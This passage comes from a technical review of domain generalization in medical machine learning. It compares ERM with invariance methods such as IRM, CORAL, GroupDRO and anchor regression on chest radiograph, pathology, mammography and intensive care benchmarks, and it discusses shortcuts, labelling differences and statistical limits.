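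A model that ignored the link with sex should be both more accurate and fairer, but no algorithm clearly improved on ERM in both respects. With sex as an input and selection on the validation region, RVP raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.712 and narrowed the average gap from 53 to 36 points, but its gap had a standard deviation of 18 points between repeats. With sex hidden and the same selection rule, IGA narrowed the average gap from 19 to 9 points, but its average AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.746.

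Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot overcome shortcuts created by subsampling. Five noisy repeats are not enough to establish this, but they do rule out a large, reliable benefit. The researchers also point out that a random classifier is perfectly fair, so a narrower gap is of little use if the model no longer identifies the patients at risk.

### Reversed shortcuts in recent imaging studies

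Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert radiographs. They selected the training images so that 95% showed either men with fluid or women without it. They tested the networks on images where sex and fluid were unrelated and on images where the link was reversed. In a second experiment, the task was to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional retinal scans. They planted an artificial shortcut in these scans, using a filter that imitates noise from image acquisition.

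The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100.

| Method | Lung fluid, no link | Lung fluid, link reversed | Drusen, no link | Drusen, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79 | 46 | 92 | 74 |
| Adversarial training | 83 | 64 | 97 | 93 |
| MMD | 74 | 49 | 94 | 82 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 88 | 85 | 97 | 97 |
| Rebalancing | 88 | 84 | 96 | 90 |

Adversarial training works like DANN, except that the second classifier predicts the shortcut instead of the hospital. The mutual-information method divides the representation into one part for the disease and one for the shortcut, and penalizes any information the two parts share. MMD also compares these two parts here, so its result is weak evidence about using MMD to match hospitals. Rebalancing repeats images with the rarer combinations, such as women with fluid, until all combinations are about equally common.

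These results are much better than those of Zhang and colleagues, but the methods had more information. Müller and Berens gave the methods the value of the shortcut for every training image, whereas a domain generalization algorithm receives only the hospital's name. With that information, simple rebalancing did about as well as the best penalty on the radiographs, and training took 2 minutes instead of 52. The radiographs came from a single hospital, so the experiment does not test whether the networks would work at other hospitals.

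Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result on two held-out datasets, APTOS and DDR. In *Look at What Matters*, they planted a visual marker in photographs of the retina so that it predicted the severity of diabetic eye disease. They tested the networks on both datasets, first with the same link between marker and severity and then with the link reversed. They measured agreement with the correct grade using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more heavily. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

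When the marker was inside the retina, reversing the link lowered ERM's score by 0.179 on APTOS and 0.167 on DDR. The drops were 0.231 and 0.230 for DECO, a domain generalization method designed for this task. They were 0.262 and 0.199 for the researchers' own method, which bases its grade on small regions that resemble lesions. Yet on unmodified held-out datasets, the researchers' method had the highest average score of those compared, 0.761 against 0.710 for ERM.

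When the marker was in a corner outside the retina, reversing the link lowered the performance of Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' method by at most 0.001. They traced this to a preprocessing step that keeps only the largest connected bright area of the photograph and so removes the corner. When a cruder mask left the marker in, the performance of the same trained networks fell by 0.245 and 0.333. So removing a known shortcut from the input was very effective, but the training method itself offered little protection.

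### One strong shortcut and many faint ones

In the first two experiments on intensive care records, the shortcut consisted of a single altered feature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real shortcuts are subtler and harder to isolate, which may be one reason the methods do no better than ERM on unmodified radiographs. The experimenters could also choose how much the shortcut varied between training regions, which developers cannot do with real hospitals.

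Many faint shortcuts can together be as useful to a model as a single strong shortcut, and they are much harder to detect. Suppose radiographs contain 100 independent cues. At Hospital A, 50 of the cues each match the disease label in 55% of cases, and the other 50 each match it in 53%. At Hospital B, the two groups are swapped. A majority vote over all 100 cues is right about 79% of the time at both hospitals, slightly better than a medical finding that is right 75% of the time.

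The differences between A and B cancel out, as they did for the two shortcuts whose sum looked invariant, so no invariance penalty would count against a model that used only the vote. If each cue agreed with the label in just 46% of cases at a new hospital, the model would be wrong about 79% of the time. Success against one planted feature is no evidence about this case, because a single feature has nothing to cancel out its variation between hospitals.

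Experiments on ordinary images also suggest that harder shortcuts reduce the advantage of these methods. Medina and colleagues, who found large gains for several methods on Colored MNIST, also used Spawrious, a set of AI-generated dog pictures in which the background predicts the breed. In an easy version that pairs each breed mainly with one background, ERM's average accuracy was 91.0% and the standard alternatives scored 93.0% to 95.1%. In a hard version with two backgrounds per breed, ERM scored 77.4%, GroupDRO 77.7%, DANN 76.8% and IRM 64.7%. The comparison is imperfect because ERM was trained on randomly sampled images and the other methods on balanced samples, and because the two versions used different backgrounds.

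## Chest radiograph and other imaging benchmarks with hospitals held out

Domain generalization algorithms rarely outperform ordinary training (ERM) at hospitals that contributed no training data, unless researchers have deliberately added a shortcut to the images. Zhang and colleagues tested seven alternatives on chest radiographs from a Spanish hospital, and none was reliably better than ERM. On breast cancer slides from five Dutch hospitals, the best invariance method beat ERM by less than half a percentage point. In chest radiography, part of the drop in performance at a new hospital probably comes from differences in how hospitals label the same findings, which no penalty in the training loss can correct.

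### Training in Boston and Stanford, testing in Alicante

Zhang and colleagues trained on 249,995 frontal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR and 191,229 from CheXpert, both American datasets. They tested on PadChest, from a hospital in Alicante, because it was their only dataset from outside the United States and because earlier work had found that models transferred worst to it. They used a third American dataset, the NIH collection (which they call ChestX-ray8), only to choose between models, as an alternative to choosing on validation patients from the two training hospitals.

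One set of networks predicted eight labels at once, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and another set predicted only pneumonia. The search for settings was the same as in the intensive care experiments, again with five repeats. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of AUROC on PadChest over the five repeats.

| Method | Eight labels, chosen on training hospitals | Eight labels, chosen on ChestX-ray8 | Pneumonia, chosen on training hospitals | Pneumonia, chosen on ChestX-ray8 |
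|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.862 ± 0.007 | 0.845 ± 0.014 | 0.718 ± 0.053 | 0.697 ± 0.046 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 ± 0.004 | 0.860 ± 0.009 | 0.725 ± 0.048 | 0.730 ± 0.034 |
| IRM | 0.857 ± 0.019 | 0.846 ± 0.011 | 0.711 ± 0.076 | 0.693 ± 0.029 |
| VREx | 0.846 ± 0.006 | 0.844 ± 0.012 | 0.719 ± 0.029 | 0.712 ± 0.034 |
| RVP | 0.847 ± 0.019 | 0.838 ± 0.015 | 0.727 ± 0.026 | 0.725 ± 0.051 |
| CORAL | 0.855 ± 0.010 | 0.850 ± 0.009 | 0.756 ± 0.007 | 0.735 ± 0.017 |
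| IGA | 0.794 ± 0.028 | 0.780 ± 0.015 | 0.639 ± 0.051 | 0.643 ± 0.055 |
| MLDG | 0.803 ± 0.009 | 0.805 ± 0.023 | 0.600 ± 0.035 | 0.578 ± 0.039 |
| Oracle, PadChest only | 0.894 ± 0.006 | 0.894 ± 0.006 | 0.841 ± 0.022 | 0.841 ± 0.022 |
| Oracle, all datasets | 0.900 ± 0.004 | 0.900 ± 0.004 | 0.812 ± 0.020 | 0.812 ± 0.020 |

When models were chosen using data from the training hospitals, ERM had the highest average across eight labels (0.862), and the alternatives scored 0.794 to 0.857. IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL were close behind ERM. IGA and MLDG trailed it by 0.068 and 0.059, about twice the 0.032 gap between ERM and the oracle trained only on PadChest. A poor choice of algorithm could therefore lower the average more than the lack of Spanish training data.

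When the researchers chose models using ChestX-ray8, GroupDRO scored highest at 0.860, while ERM fell to 0.845 from the 0.862 it had scored under the other selection rule. GroupDRO therefore led mainly because the new rule selected worse ERM networks. Choosing models on a real third hospital lowered ERM's score on both tasks, whereas choosing on a separate validation region had often raised it considerably in the experiments with planted shortcuts.

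The loss was much larger for pneumonia alone, where ERM scored 0.718 and the PadChest oracle scored 0.841. CORAL reached 0.756, which would close almost a third of that gap if the gain is real.

### What one test hospital and five repeats can establish

CORAL's lead over ERM on pneumonia, 0.038, is smaller than the standard deviation of ERM's scores, 0.053. With five repeats per method, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.10, so the data is compatible with no gain or a large one. CORAL was also the best of seven alternatives, so its lead is probably partly luck. An 80% chance of detecting a true lead of this size would have required about 16 repeats per method.

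CORAL's pneumonia scores also varied less than ERM's, with a standard deviation of 0.007 against 0.053, or 0.017 against 0.046 when ChestX-ray8 was the validation set. Steadier results would help a developer who trains a model only once. However, a standard deviation estimated from five values is very uncertain, and CORAL was no steadier than ERM on eight labels when data from the training hospitals were used for model selection.

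Each repeat changes the data split, the starting weights and the settings but tests on the same hospital in Alicante, so more repeats would not show whether an algorithm helps at new hospitals in general. An algorithm that is no better than ERM overall has an even chance of beating it at any single hospital, and about a 3% chance of beating it at all five of five hospitals. Holding out each of the four datasets in turn would have given four test hospitals, although the training sets would have overlapped.

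Using only two training hospitals also limits the result, because VREx, IRM and CORAL learn what to ignore from differences between training hospitals. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these methods add little when a developer has two large American datasets, but weaker evidence about what they could do with twenty hospitals.

Zhang and colleagues also did not include DANN or any other adversarial method, so their study gives no evidence about training against a hospital detector. They mention an earlier study of pneumonia detection on four chest radiograph datasets, in which a variant of IRM gave marginal improvements.

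### When hospitals label the same finding differently

In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) trained networks on each of the large public chest radiograph datasets, tested them on the others, and compared results for 18 labels. They argue that much of the drop in performance on the other datasets comes from differences in labelling.

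Labels for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them transferred best. The worst was "infiltration", a loosely defined term for hazy areas, for which Cohen and colleagues describe performance as inverted between PadChest and NIH. For pneumonia, the network trained on NIH data did badly elsewhere, and networks trained elsewhere did badly on NIH images but well on other datasets. The researchers argue that if only the images differed between hospitals, it would be surprising for more than half of the labels to transfer well while the rest varied so much.

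The odd behavior of the NIH pneumonia label may also explain why ChestX-ray8 was a poor validation set for Zhang and colleagues. Choosing the network that best predicts this label favors networks that match an unusual standard for pneumonia.

More direct evidence comes from NIH images that other groups relabelled. For pneumonia, the agreement between old and new labels had an F1 score of only 10%, mainly because the two datasets used the word for different things. The new "pneumonia" label came from a competition in which a radiologist marked each image for any lung opacity, a much broader category. Radiologists marked about 32% of the competition's images as positive. If a narrower rule marked 2% of the same images, F1 could not exceed 12%, even if every image it marked was also positive under the broad rule. Where two sets of manual labels both covered opacity, the F1 score was 73%.

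Radiologists also disagree when they apply the same definition. In one of these relabelling projects, three readers did not all agree on about 10% of images for opacity and 6% for nodules or masses. Two software tools that extracted labels from the MIMIC-CXR reports disagreed on at most 2.6% of cases for any label. Cohen and colleagues conclude that better software would not solve the problem, because the differences come from what radiologists see and choose to report.

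In their abstract, they attribute poor generalization to a shift in the labels and say it is "not due to a shift in the images". Their evidence doesn't establish this, because none of their experiments changed the labels while keeping the images fixed, or the reverse. For example, small nodules might transfer badly because image processing blurs them, while an enlarged heart remains visible on any scanner. Rafferty and colleagues later found that the performance loss between datasets depended more on the pair of datasets than on the choice of model, but differences in images, patients or labels could also explain that result.

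Labelling differences would still limit any method that learns only from the training hospitals. Suppose those hospitals label every lung opacity as pneumonia, and a model learns to detect opacities perfectly without using shortcuts. Doctors at the new hospital also use fever and blood tests, so opacities appear in only 60% of the patients they label as having pneumonia and in 5% of the others. The model's AUROC there is (0.60 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.775. ERM and every invariance method would get the same score if they learned the training hospitals' rule correctly.

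Even if the training hospitals label images differently from one another, neither IRM nor plain CORAL would learn the labelling rule used at a third hospital. IRM may stop using an opacity as evidence because its relation to the label varies between the training hospitals. Plain CORAL would not respond to the labelling difference if the hospitals' images were alike.

In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, the training hospitals may not have differed in labelling standard. The software that labelled CheXpert also produced one of the two published sets of labels for MIMIC-CXR. In PadChest, physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand and a neural network labelled the rest. An oracle trained on PadChest can learn that dataset's labelling standard, so part of the oracle's 0.123 lead over ERM on pneumonia may be unattainable for any domain generalization method.

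Cohen and colleagues tested none of these algorithms, so their study does not measure how much of the gap the algorithms could close. They advise against fine-tuning on local data, since the model may only adapt to local labelling habits. They suggest naming the source of the labels in each prediction, for example "NIH Pneumonia", so that users know which standard the model learned.

### Changing the training data instead of the loss

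Tetteh, Viviano and colleagues (2021) kept ordinary training but balanced the sampling of training images across several chest radiograph datasets. In *Multi-Domain Balanced Sampling Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, they report that this improved predictions on data from other sources.

Zhang and colleagues built their software on DomainBed, which draws the same number of examples from each training domain in every batch, so their ERM baseline may already have had this advantage. A paper that compares a new penalty with unbalanced ERM could credit the penalty with an improvement that comes from balanced sampling.

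A network can still use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis when disease rates differ between hospitals, even if each hospital contributes the same number of images. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied this effect by adding a second hospital's data to a training set. They tested nine labels on every ordered pair of four datasets (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest), for 108 comparisons.

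To measure worst-group accuracy, the researchers divided the test patients into four groups by hospital and by whether they had the disease, then reported the lowest accuracy among the groups. Each comparison tested a model trained on one hospital and a model trained on two, using the same patients from both hospitals. Training on data from both hospitals should have given the second model an advantage, but its worst-group accuracy was lower in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. The share rose to 51% when the researchers kept the size of the training set fixed.

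To test whether the hospital shortcut was responsible, Compton and colleagues separated patients the shortcut would classify correctly from those it would misclassify. For example, if pneumonia is more common in MIMIC-CXR than in NIH, a model that uses the source as a clue should do better on MIMIC-CXR patients with pneumonia and NIH patients without it, and worse on the others. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where adding a hospital hurt performance, accuracy rose among the patients the shortcut favors and fell among the rest.

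That pattern is good evidence that the models used the source of the image, because a change in the decision threshold would not easily produce it. If the added hospital has few cases, the model may estimate lower risks for everyone and flag fewer patients. Accuracy would then rise for healthy patients and fall for sick ones at both hospitals, whether or not the shortcut favors them. The size of the fall in worst-group accuracy is harder to interpret because it depends on the threshold. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was 0.16, so the threshold was probably far too high for sick patients.

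Adding a hospital to the training data almost always helped with an enlarged heart but rarely with pneumonia. Pneumonia is harder to detect, so the model may rely more on signs of which hospital an image came from. For most diseases, the result was worse when the disease was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one.

These results qualify the earlier argument that a sufficiently different hospital can make ERM stop using a shortcut. If the added hospital has a different disease rate, it creates a new shortcut, because the source of an image predicts disease. The oracles in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark may show both effects. Adding the American data to PadChest raised the oracle's score for eight labels from 0.894 to 0.900, but lowered it for pneumonia from 0.841 to 0.812.

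Removing the difference in disease rates between hospitals usually helped. Compton and colleagues dropped healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate until the two rates matched. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding a hospital had hurt, but in 14 of the 47, training on one hospital was still better. In the 61 comparisons where adding a hospital had helped, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy 26 times, probably because it discards data.

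The study tested every two-hospital model only on the hospitals it was trained on, so it doesn't show how well balancing works at a third hospital. It does suggest that balancing disease rates across hospitals would make a fairer test of invariance penalties. IRM and the matching methods would then no longer penalize a valid medical sign merely because the disease is more common at one hospital. Zhang and colleagues left the rates unequal in their unmodified benchmark.

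### Breast cancer slides from five Dutch hospitals

Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides, comes closer to that test. The task is to tell whether a small square of tissue, called a patch, contains breast cancer that has spread. Each of the five hospitals contributes equal numbers of patches with and without tumor. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan the slides, and the labels are fairly objective.

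This dataset is part of WILDS, a set of benchmarks that Koh and colleagues introduced in a December 2020 preprint. Zhang and colleagues cite that preprint for early results on the dataset, in which two invariance methods, IRM and CORAL, were both more than ten percentage points less accurate than ERM.

A later comparison found no comparable deficit. In *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024) tested 30 algorithms on the WILDS patches but held out each of the five hospitals in turn. They tried three random combinations of settings for each algorithm, with three training runs per combination, and chose models using patches from the training hospitals. They repeated the experiment with 1% of the data, or about 4,560 patches. The table gives average accuracy in percent at the held-out hospitals.

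| Method | All patches | 1% of patches |
|---|---|---|
| ERM with stain augmentation | 96.4 | 90.2 |
| CORAL | 96.0 | 85.3 |
| ERM | 95.6 | 88.2 |
| ERM, pretrained on tissue images | 95.4 | 94.9 |
| IRM | 94.9 | 88.1 |
| GroupDRO | 94.6 | 88.1 |
| VREx | 94.2 | 90.2 |
| MMD | 94.2 | 89.7 |
| DANN | 91.8 | 84.9 |

Stain augmentation, which randomly varies the colors of the tissue stain during ordinary training, ranked first of the 30 methods when they were trained on all the data. It targets a difference that pathologists already know about. CORAL ranked second and ERM third, but CORAL fell to third from last with 1% of the data. DANN did worse than ERM with both amounts of data, even though equal class shares remove the usual objection to matching methods.

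VREx and MMD beat ERM by about two points on the small dataset but trailed it by 1.4 points on the full one. A penalty may reduce overfitting when there are few patients, as the theory allows. But starting from a network pretrained on tissue images helped more, adding 6.7 points on the small dataset. Stain normalization, which adjusts every image to one reference color scheme, also helped on the small dataset (92.0%) but not on the full one (93.3%).

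The hospitals in Camelyon17 are not fully independent, because two of them used the same scanner. When either was the test hospital, the training data already included images from its scanner. Results were high at all five hospitals, and average scores differed by only about 3.5 points between the easiest and the hardest. This left little room for a domain generalization algorithm to improve on ERM.

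ERM ranked lower over all three tasks in the benchmark, 17th of 30, mostly because of a task where the domains were types of cancer. In another task, the domains were tumors of different organs and species. Neither task measures performance at a new hospital. The search also covered only three combinations of settings, which is few for methods with an extra penalty weight to tune, and IGA's 55.5% on Camelyon17 reflects training that failed to converge.

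### Large pretrained models

Many recent imaging systems start from a foundation model, a network pretrained on a very large collection of images. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) report in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* that an invariance penalty still helps such models. They fine-tuned two pathology foundation models, UNI and CONCH-v1.5, to distinguish two types of lung cancer, using a form of MMD that compares hospitals separately for each label. The dataset had 300 patches from each of six hospitals, with equal numbers of each cancer type.

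Models were trained on four hospitals and tested on the other two, for all 15 possible splits. The invariance method raised average balanced accuracy at the unseen hospitals from 81.6% to 83.8% with UNI and from 80.5% to 82.5% with CONCH-v1.5. This is one of the clearer gains for such a method in medical imaging, and the test covers more combinations of hospitals than the chest radiograph benchmark.

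The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the gain, though, because the baseline was a simple classifier trained on the frozen model's output, while the new method also adjusted the model itself. The comparison lacks a control with the same fine-tuning and the penalty weight set to zero, which would be ERM. When Vardi and colleagues kept UNI frozen and trained a small added layer instead, accuracy was 82.5%, so more than half of UNI's gain depended on fine-tuning.

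UNI's gain of 2.2 points is also larger than the 1.4 points by which the baseline trailed classifiers trained and tested at the same hospital, so some of the gain looks like a general improvement in recognizing the two cancers. This reasoning does not apply to CONCH-v1.5, whose gain was smaller than the corresponding gap.

Vardi and colleagues obtained larger gains, of 3.2 to 10.8 points, when the method could use unlabelled patches from the target hospital. This is domain adaptation, and the main experiment tested the method on the same patches it had adapted to. The gains also depended on the mix of cases. When 70% of the target patches belonged to one cancer type, UNI's gain on lung cancer fell from 6.0 points to 1.7.

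In mammography, results were mixed. Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues, in *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*, presented at the MICCAI 2025 conference, pooled ten datasets and trained simple classifiers on the output of frozen foundation models. With MammoCLIP, a model pretrained on mammograms, the average F1 scores were these:

| Method | Diagnosis | Breast density |
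|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| DANN | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| GroupDRO | 0.57 | 0.66 |

GroupDRO did better than pooled training on breast density, and its results varied less between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.08 instead of 0.17. It did worse than pooled training on diagnosis, and DANN did worse than pooled training on both tasks.

Germani and colleagues did not hold out any hospital in this comparison. They split the patients in every dataset into 70% for training and 30% for testing, so a classifier could gain accuracy by recognizing which dataset a scan came from. The Lebanese dataset, for example, has 1,993 benign scans and only 2 malignant ones, so a classifier that recognized it could call every scan benign and almost always be right. A method that removed this shortcut would lose accuracy on the test but might still do better at a hospital outside the study.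 DANN probably did not remove it, since its features remained more informative about the dataset than about the diagnosis.

The study shows that classifiers trained on one dataset can transfer badly to others. With MammoCLIP, their average F1 score for diagnosis was 0.73 on the dataset they were trained on but 0.32 on the others, even though MammoCLIP had been pretrained on mammograms.

In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) studied a different task, outlining organs in three-dimensional scans. They used a foundation model whose features hardly change between scanners and types of scan. Training on these stable features alone did not beat training on the original images with strong augmentation. They argue that the original images contain useful information that the features lack.

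Their results also suggest that a new hospital is a milder change than a new type of scan. On prostate scans from unseen sites, ERM's outlines had an overlap score (Dice) of 83.0 out of 100, and six alternatives scored between 82.1 and 84.1. On abdominal organs, where the type of scan changed, ERM scored 57.4, while a method that passes images through random filters and blends the results scored 66.5. Like stain augmentation, this method widens the range of images the network trains on and doesn't require hospital labels.

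*Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared five foundation models trained on images and text with three conventional networks. It did not combine any of these models with a domain generalization algorithm. On private data from Chinese hospitals, the mean AUROC over four findings ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 for the foundation models. Two of the conventional networks, ResNet and DenseNet, scored 0.91 and 0.84, higher than three of the five foundation models.

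These differences are far larger than those between ERM and its close competitors on PadChest. But the models also differed in training data, labels and architecture, so the comparison can't show which of these made the best models transfer well. Even the best model, MAVL, was less accurate for patients unlike those it had trained on. Its AUROC for pneumonia was 0.95 in adults and 0.81 in children.

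## Intensive care and health record benchmarks with hospitals held out

On intensive care records, most domain generalization algorithms do no better at new hospitals than ordinary training (ERM). The first large comparison had little room to show a benefit, because ERM already predicted deaths in the held-out American region as well as models trained there. Rockenschaub and colleagues later used databases from three countries, where ERM did lose accuracy, and none of the five algorithms they tested was consistently better. The main exception is anchor regression. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) found in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* that it could reduce prediction errors in several of nine databases, usually by 1% to 3%.

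### A held-out region with nothing to repair

Zhang and colleagues held out eICU's South region because its patients' demographics looked the most distinct. ERM, trained on the Midwest, West and Northeast, predicted deaths there with an AUROC of 0.879. An oracle model trained on all regions scored 0.878. An oracle trained only on the South scored lower, at 0.852, probably because it had fewer training patients.

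The seven alternatives scored between 0.856 and 0.876. When the researchers chose models on the separate validation region, ERM scored 0.871 and the alternatives 0.851 to 0.869. ERM came first both times, but an algorithm that removes shortcuts could at best have tied with it. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that the algorithms can't be fairly judged from this test. Strong invariance penalties also lowered the score in this test region, as described earlier.

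Other parts of eICU may be harder. When Wu and colleagues held out the Midwest, their ordinary model was slightly worse than the oracle at predicting death and much worse at predicting readmission. How well a database tests domain generalization can therefore depend on the region held out and the outcome predicted.

Spathis and Hyland (2022), in *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Multi-center Critical Care Data*, searched eICU for hospitals that behave differently. They kept the 127 hospitals with at least 50 patient stays. For each one, they trained a model on all the others and compared its AUROC at the held-out hospital with its AUROC on new patients from the training hospitals. They took the fifth of hospitals with the largest drops and used the 12 largest of these for testing and the other eight for validation.

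ERM scored 0.71 on the test group, far below the 0.84 to 0.88 that models in the search had reached on new patients from their own training hospitals. But an oracle model trained only on the test group also scored 0.71, and one trained on all the hospitals scored 0.72. The oracle trained only on the test group had just 1,525 training patients, so Spathis and Hyland repeated the comparison with every model trained on about that many. ERM then scored 0.68, and the two oracles scored 0.67 and 0.69.

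The hospitals looked unusual, but access to their data did not help. How they were selected may explain this. Most of the candidates were small hospitals, where a few deaths can determine the AUROC, and the search favored hospitals whose test patients happened to be hard to rank. If the final comparison used those same patients, as the description suggests, every model, including the oracles, would score badly.

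The 95% intervals extend about 0.08 on either side of each score, so a moderate benefit from local data could have gone undetected, as Spathis and Hyland acknowledge. They also suggest that the risk of death, given a patient's vital signs, may hardly differ between hospitals, or that processing eICU removed some of the differences. They expect length of stay to be a harder test because it depends more on how a hospital operates.

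### Four databases and five algorithms

Rockenschaub and colleagues combined eICU with three single-hospital databases: AUMCdb from Amsterdam, HiRID from Switzerland and MIMIC-IV from Boston. After they removed children and stays with too little data, 311,400 of the 334,812 intensive care stays remained. A neural network used 52 measurements, such as heart rate and blood test results, to predict three outcomes. After 24 hours, it predicted whether the patient would die in intensive care. Every hour, it predicted whether acute kidney injury or sepsis would begin within the next six hours.

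These databases differ enough to test how well models generalize to new hospitals. A network trained to predict kidney injury on AUMCdb scored 0.885 on new patients from that database but only 0.675 on eICU, where a network trained on eICU scored 0.875.

For each of the three outcomes, the researchers trained on three databases and tested on the fourth, using each database as the test set once, so each algorithm had 12 comparisons with ERM. They tried ten random combinations of settings and chose among them using patients from the training databases. The table gives the AUROC for kidney injury on each test database and the average over the four databases for the other two outcomes.

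| Method | Kidney injury, AUMCdb | Kidney injury, HiRID | Kidney injury, eICU | Kidney injury, MIMIC-IV | Deaths, average | Sepsis, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.818 | 0.747 |
| CORAL | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 | 0.816 | 0.744 |
| VREx | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 | 0.814 | 0.691 |
| Fishr | 0.699 | 0.730 | 0.636 | 0.696 | 0.744 | 0.590 |
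| MLDG | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.743 | 0.825 | 0.821 | 0.737 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.740 |
| Oracle, test database only | 0.885 | 0.826 | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.774 |

GroupDRO had the best record, with significantly better results than ERM in 2 of 12 comparisons and significantly worse results in none. But its average score over all 12 was only 0.001 higher than ERM's, and for sepsis it scored 0.014 lower on AUMCdb and 0.012 lower on HiRID.

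Two significant results out of 12 are also weak evidence that an algorithm helps. Rockenschaub and colleagues counted a difference as significant at p < 0.1, using a paired test on five training folds. With five pairs, a two-sided test of this kind reaches that level only when one method wins on every fold, which gives p = 0.0625. If no algorithm made any difference and the folds were independent, there would still be nearly a one-in-four chance that at least one of the five algorithms would significantly beat ordinary training in two or more of its 12 comparisons.

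VREx had the largest single gain, raising the score for kidney injury on HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754, which closed half the gap to the oracle. On eICU, VREx lowered the score from 0.804 to 0.656. CORAL and Fishr also beat ERM on HiRID and trailed it on the other three databases.

HiRID seems to be unusual for this outcome. A network trained on HiRID alone scored 0.826 on HiRID but 0.640 to 0.704 on the other databases. Urine output is part of the definition of kidney injury, and HiRID records it as a rate, whereas the researchers had to calculate the rate from volumes in the other databases. A penalty may make the model lose useful evidence when it has to reconcile HiRID with other training databases, but not when HiRID is the test database.

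The range of penalty weights probably made the losses larger, because it did not let tuning reduce CORAL, VREx or Fishr to ERM. GroupDRO and MLDG had milder settings and mostly stayed closer to ERM. With a small weight, VREx might have avoided the loss on eICU, but it might also have lost the gain on HiRID.

### Pooling works best with compatible hospitals

Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude that pooled training did roughly as well as the best single training database, but the results differed by task. For sepsis, the pooled network beat every single-source network on all four test databases, by 0.014 to 0.024. For kidney injury, it trailed the best single-source network on all four, by 0.013 to 0.038.

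For kidney injury on eICU, a network trained only on MIMIC-IV scored 0.842, higher than pooled ERM and all five algorithms, so the choice of training data mattered more here than the choice of algorithm. Pooling is still a sensible default because a developer would rarely know in advance which single source to pick.

The journal version of the study, *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2024), reports the same main figures and again finds no noticeable improvement from the algorithms. It adds that good performance at a new hospital depended on having compatible hospitals in the training data.

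Training on several cohorts may help even without extra data. *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* (Schinkel, Bennis and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on several cohorts could do significantly better in new settings than models trained on the same amount of data from one cohort.

More hospitals could also help the algorithms, since three training databases may be too few to reveal which relationships are stable. However, Rockenschaub and colleagues point out that ERM also improves as hospitals are added. They ask whether specialised algorithms help most at some intermediate number of hospitals.

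Some of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in labelling, as in chest radiography. HiRID had no records of microbiological cultures and those in eICU were unreliable, so the researchers identified suspected infection in both datasets from antibiotics alone. In AUMCdb and MIMIC-IV they required both antibiotics and a culture. They also excluded 80 of eICU's 208 hospitals from the sepsis task because those hospitals had no recorded cases.

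The comparison of algorithms used only AUROC, which doesn't measure whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. Pooled networks often overestimated risk at the new hospital, and the study doesn't show whether any of the algorithms reduced this error.

### How anchor regression works

Anchor regression penalizes a model for predicting too high or too low, on average, in any one training database. The difference between a patient's actual outcome and the prediction is called the residual. For a linear model, Londschien and colleagues choose the coefficients β that minimize

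Σₑ [ Σ_(i in e) (yᵢ − Xᵢβ)² + (γ − 1) (1/nₑ) ( Σ_(i in e) (yᵢ − Xᵢβ) )² ].

Here yᵢ is the outcome for example i, Xᵢ contains its inputs, nₑ is the number of examples in database e, and γ ≥ 1 sets the strength of the penalty. The anchor is the variable that defines the groups, in this case the database's name.

The formula is easier to interpret if mₑ is the average residual in database e and vₑ is the variance of its residuals. The sum of squared residuals is then nₑ(vₑ + mₑ²), and the penalty adds (γ − 1)nₑmₑ². The whole loss is therefore

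Σₑ nₑ (vₑ + γ mₑ²).

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ increases the penalty on systematic errors in a database but not on scatter around the average.

The penalty can detect when a model relies on a treatment that doctors use at different rates in different databases. For example, doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to severely ill patients, so a model may treat the drug as a sign of a bad outcome. Suppose two databases have equally ill patients with the same average outcome, but doctors give the drug to 60% of patients in one and 40% in the other. If the model adds 0.5 to its prediction for every patient on the drug, its average prediction is 0.1 higher in the first database. The average residuals are then −0.05 and +0.05, and the penalty discourages reliance on the drug.

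If one hospital has sicker patients, and their measurements fully account for their worse outcomes, the average residual stays at zero and the penalty doesn't apply to this difference. CORAL would penalize it because CORAL compares only the patients' features.

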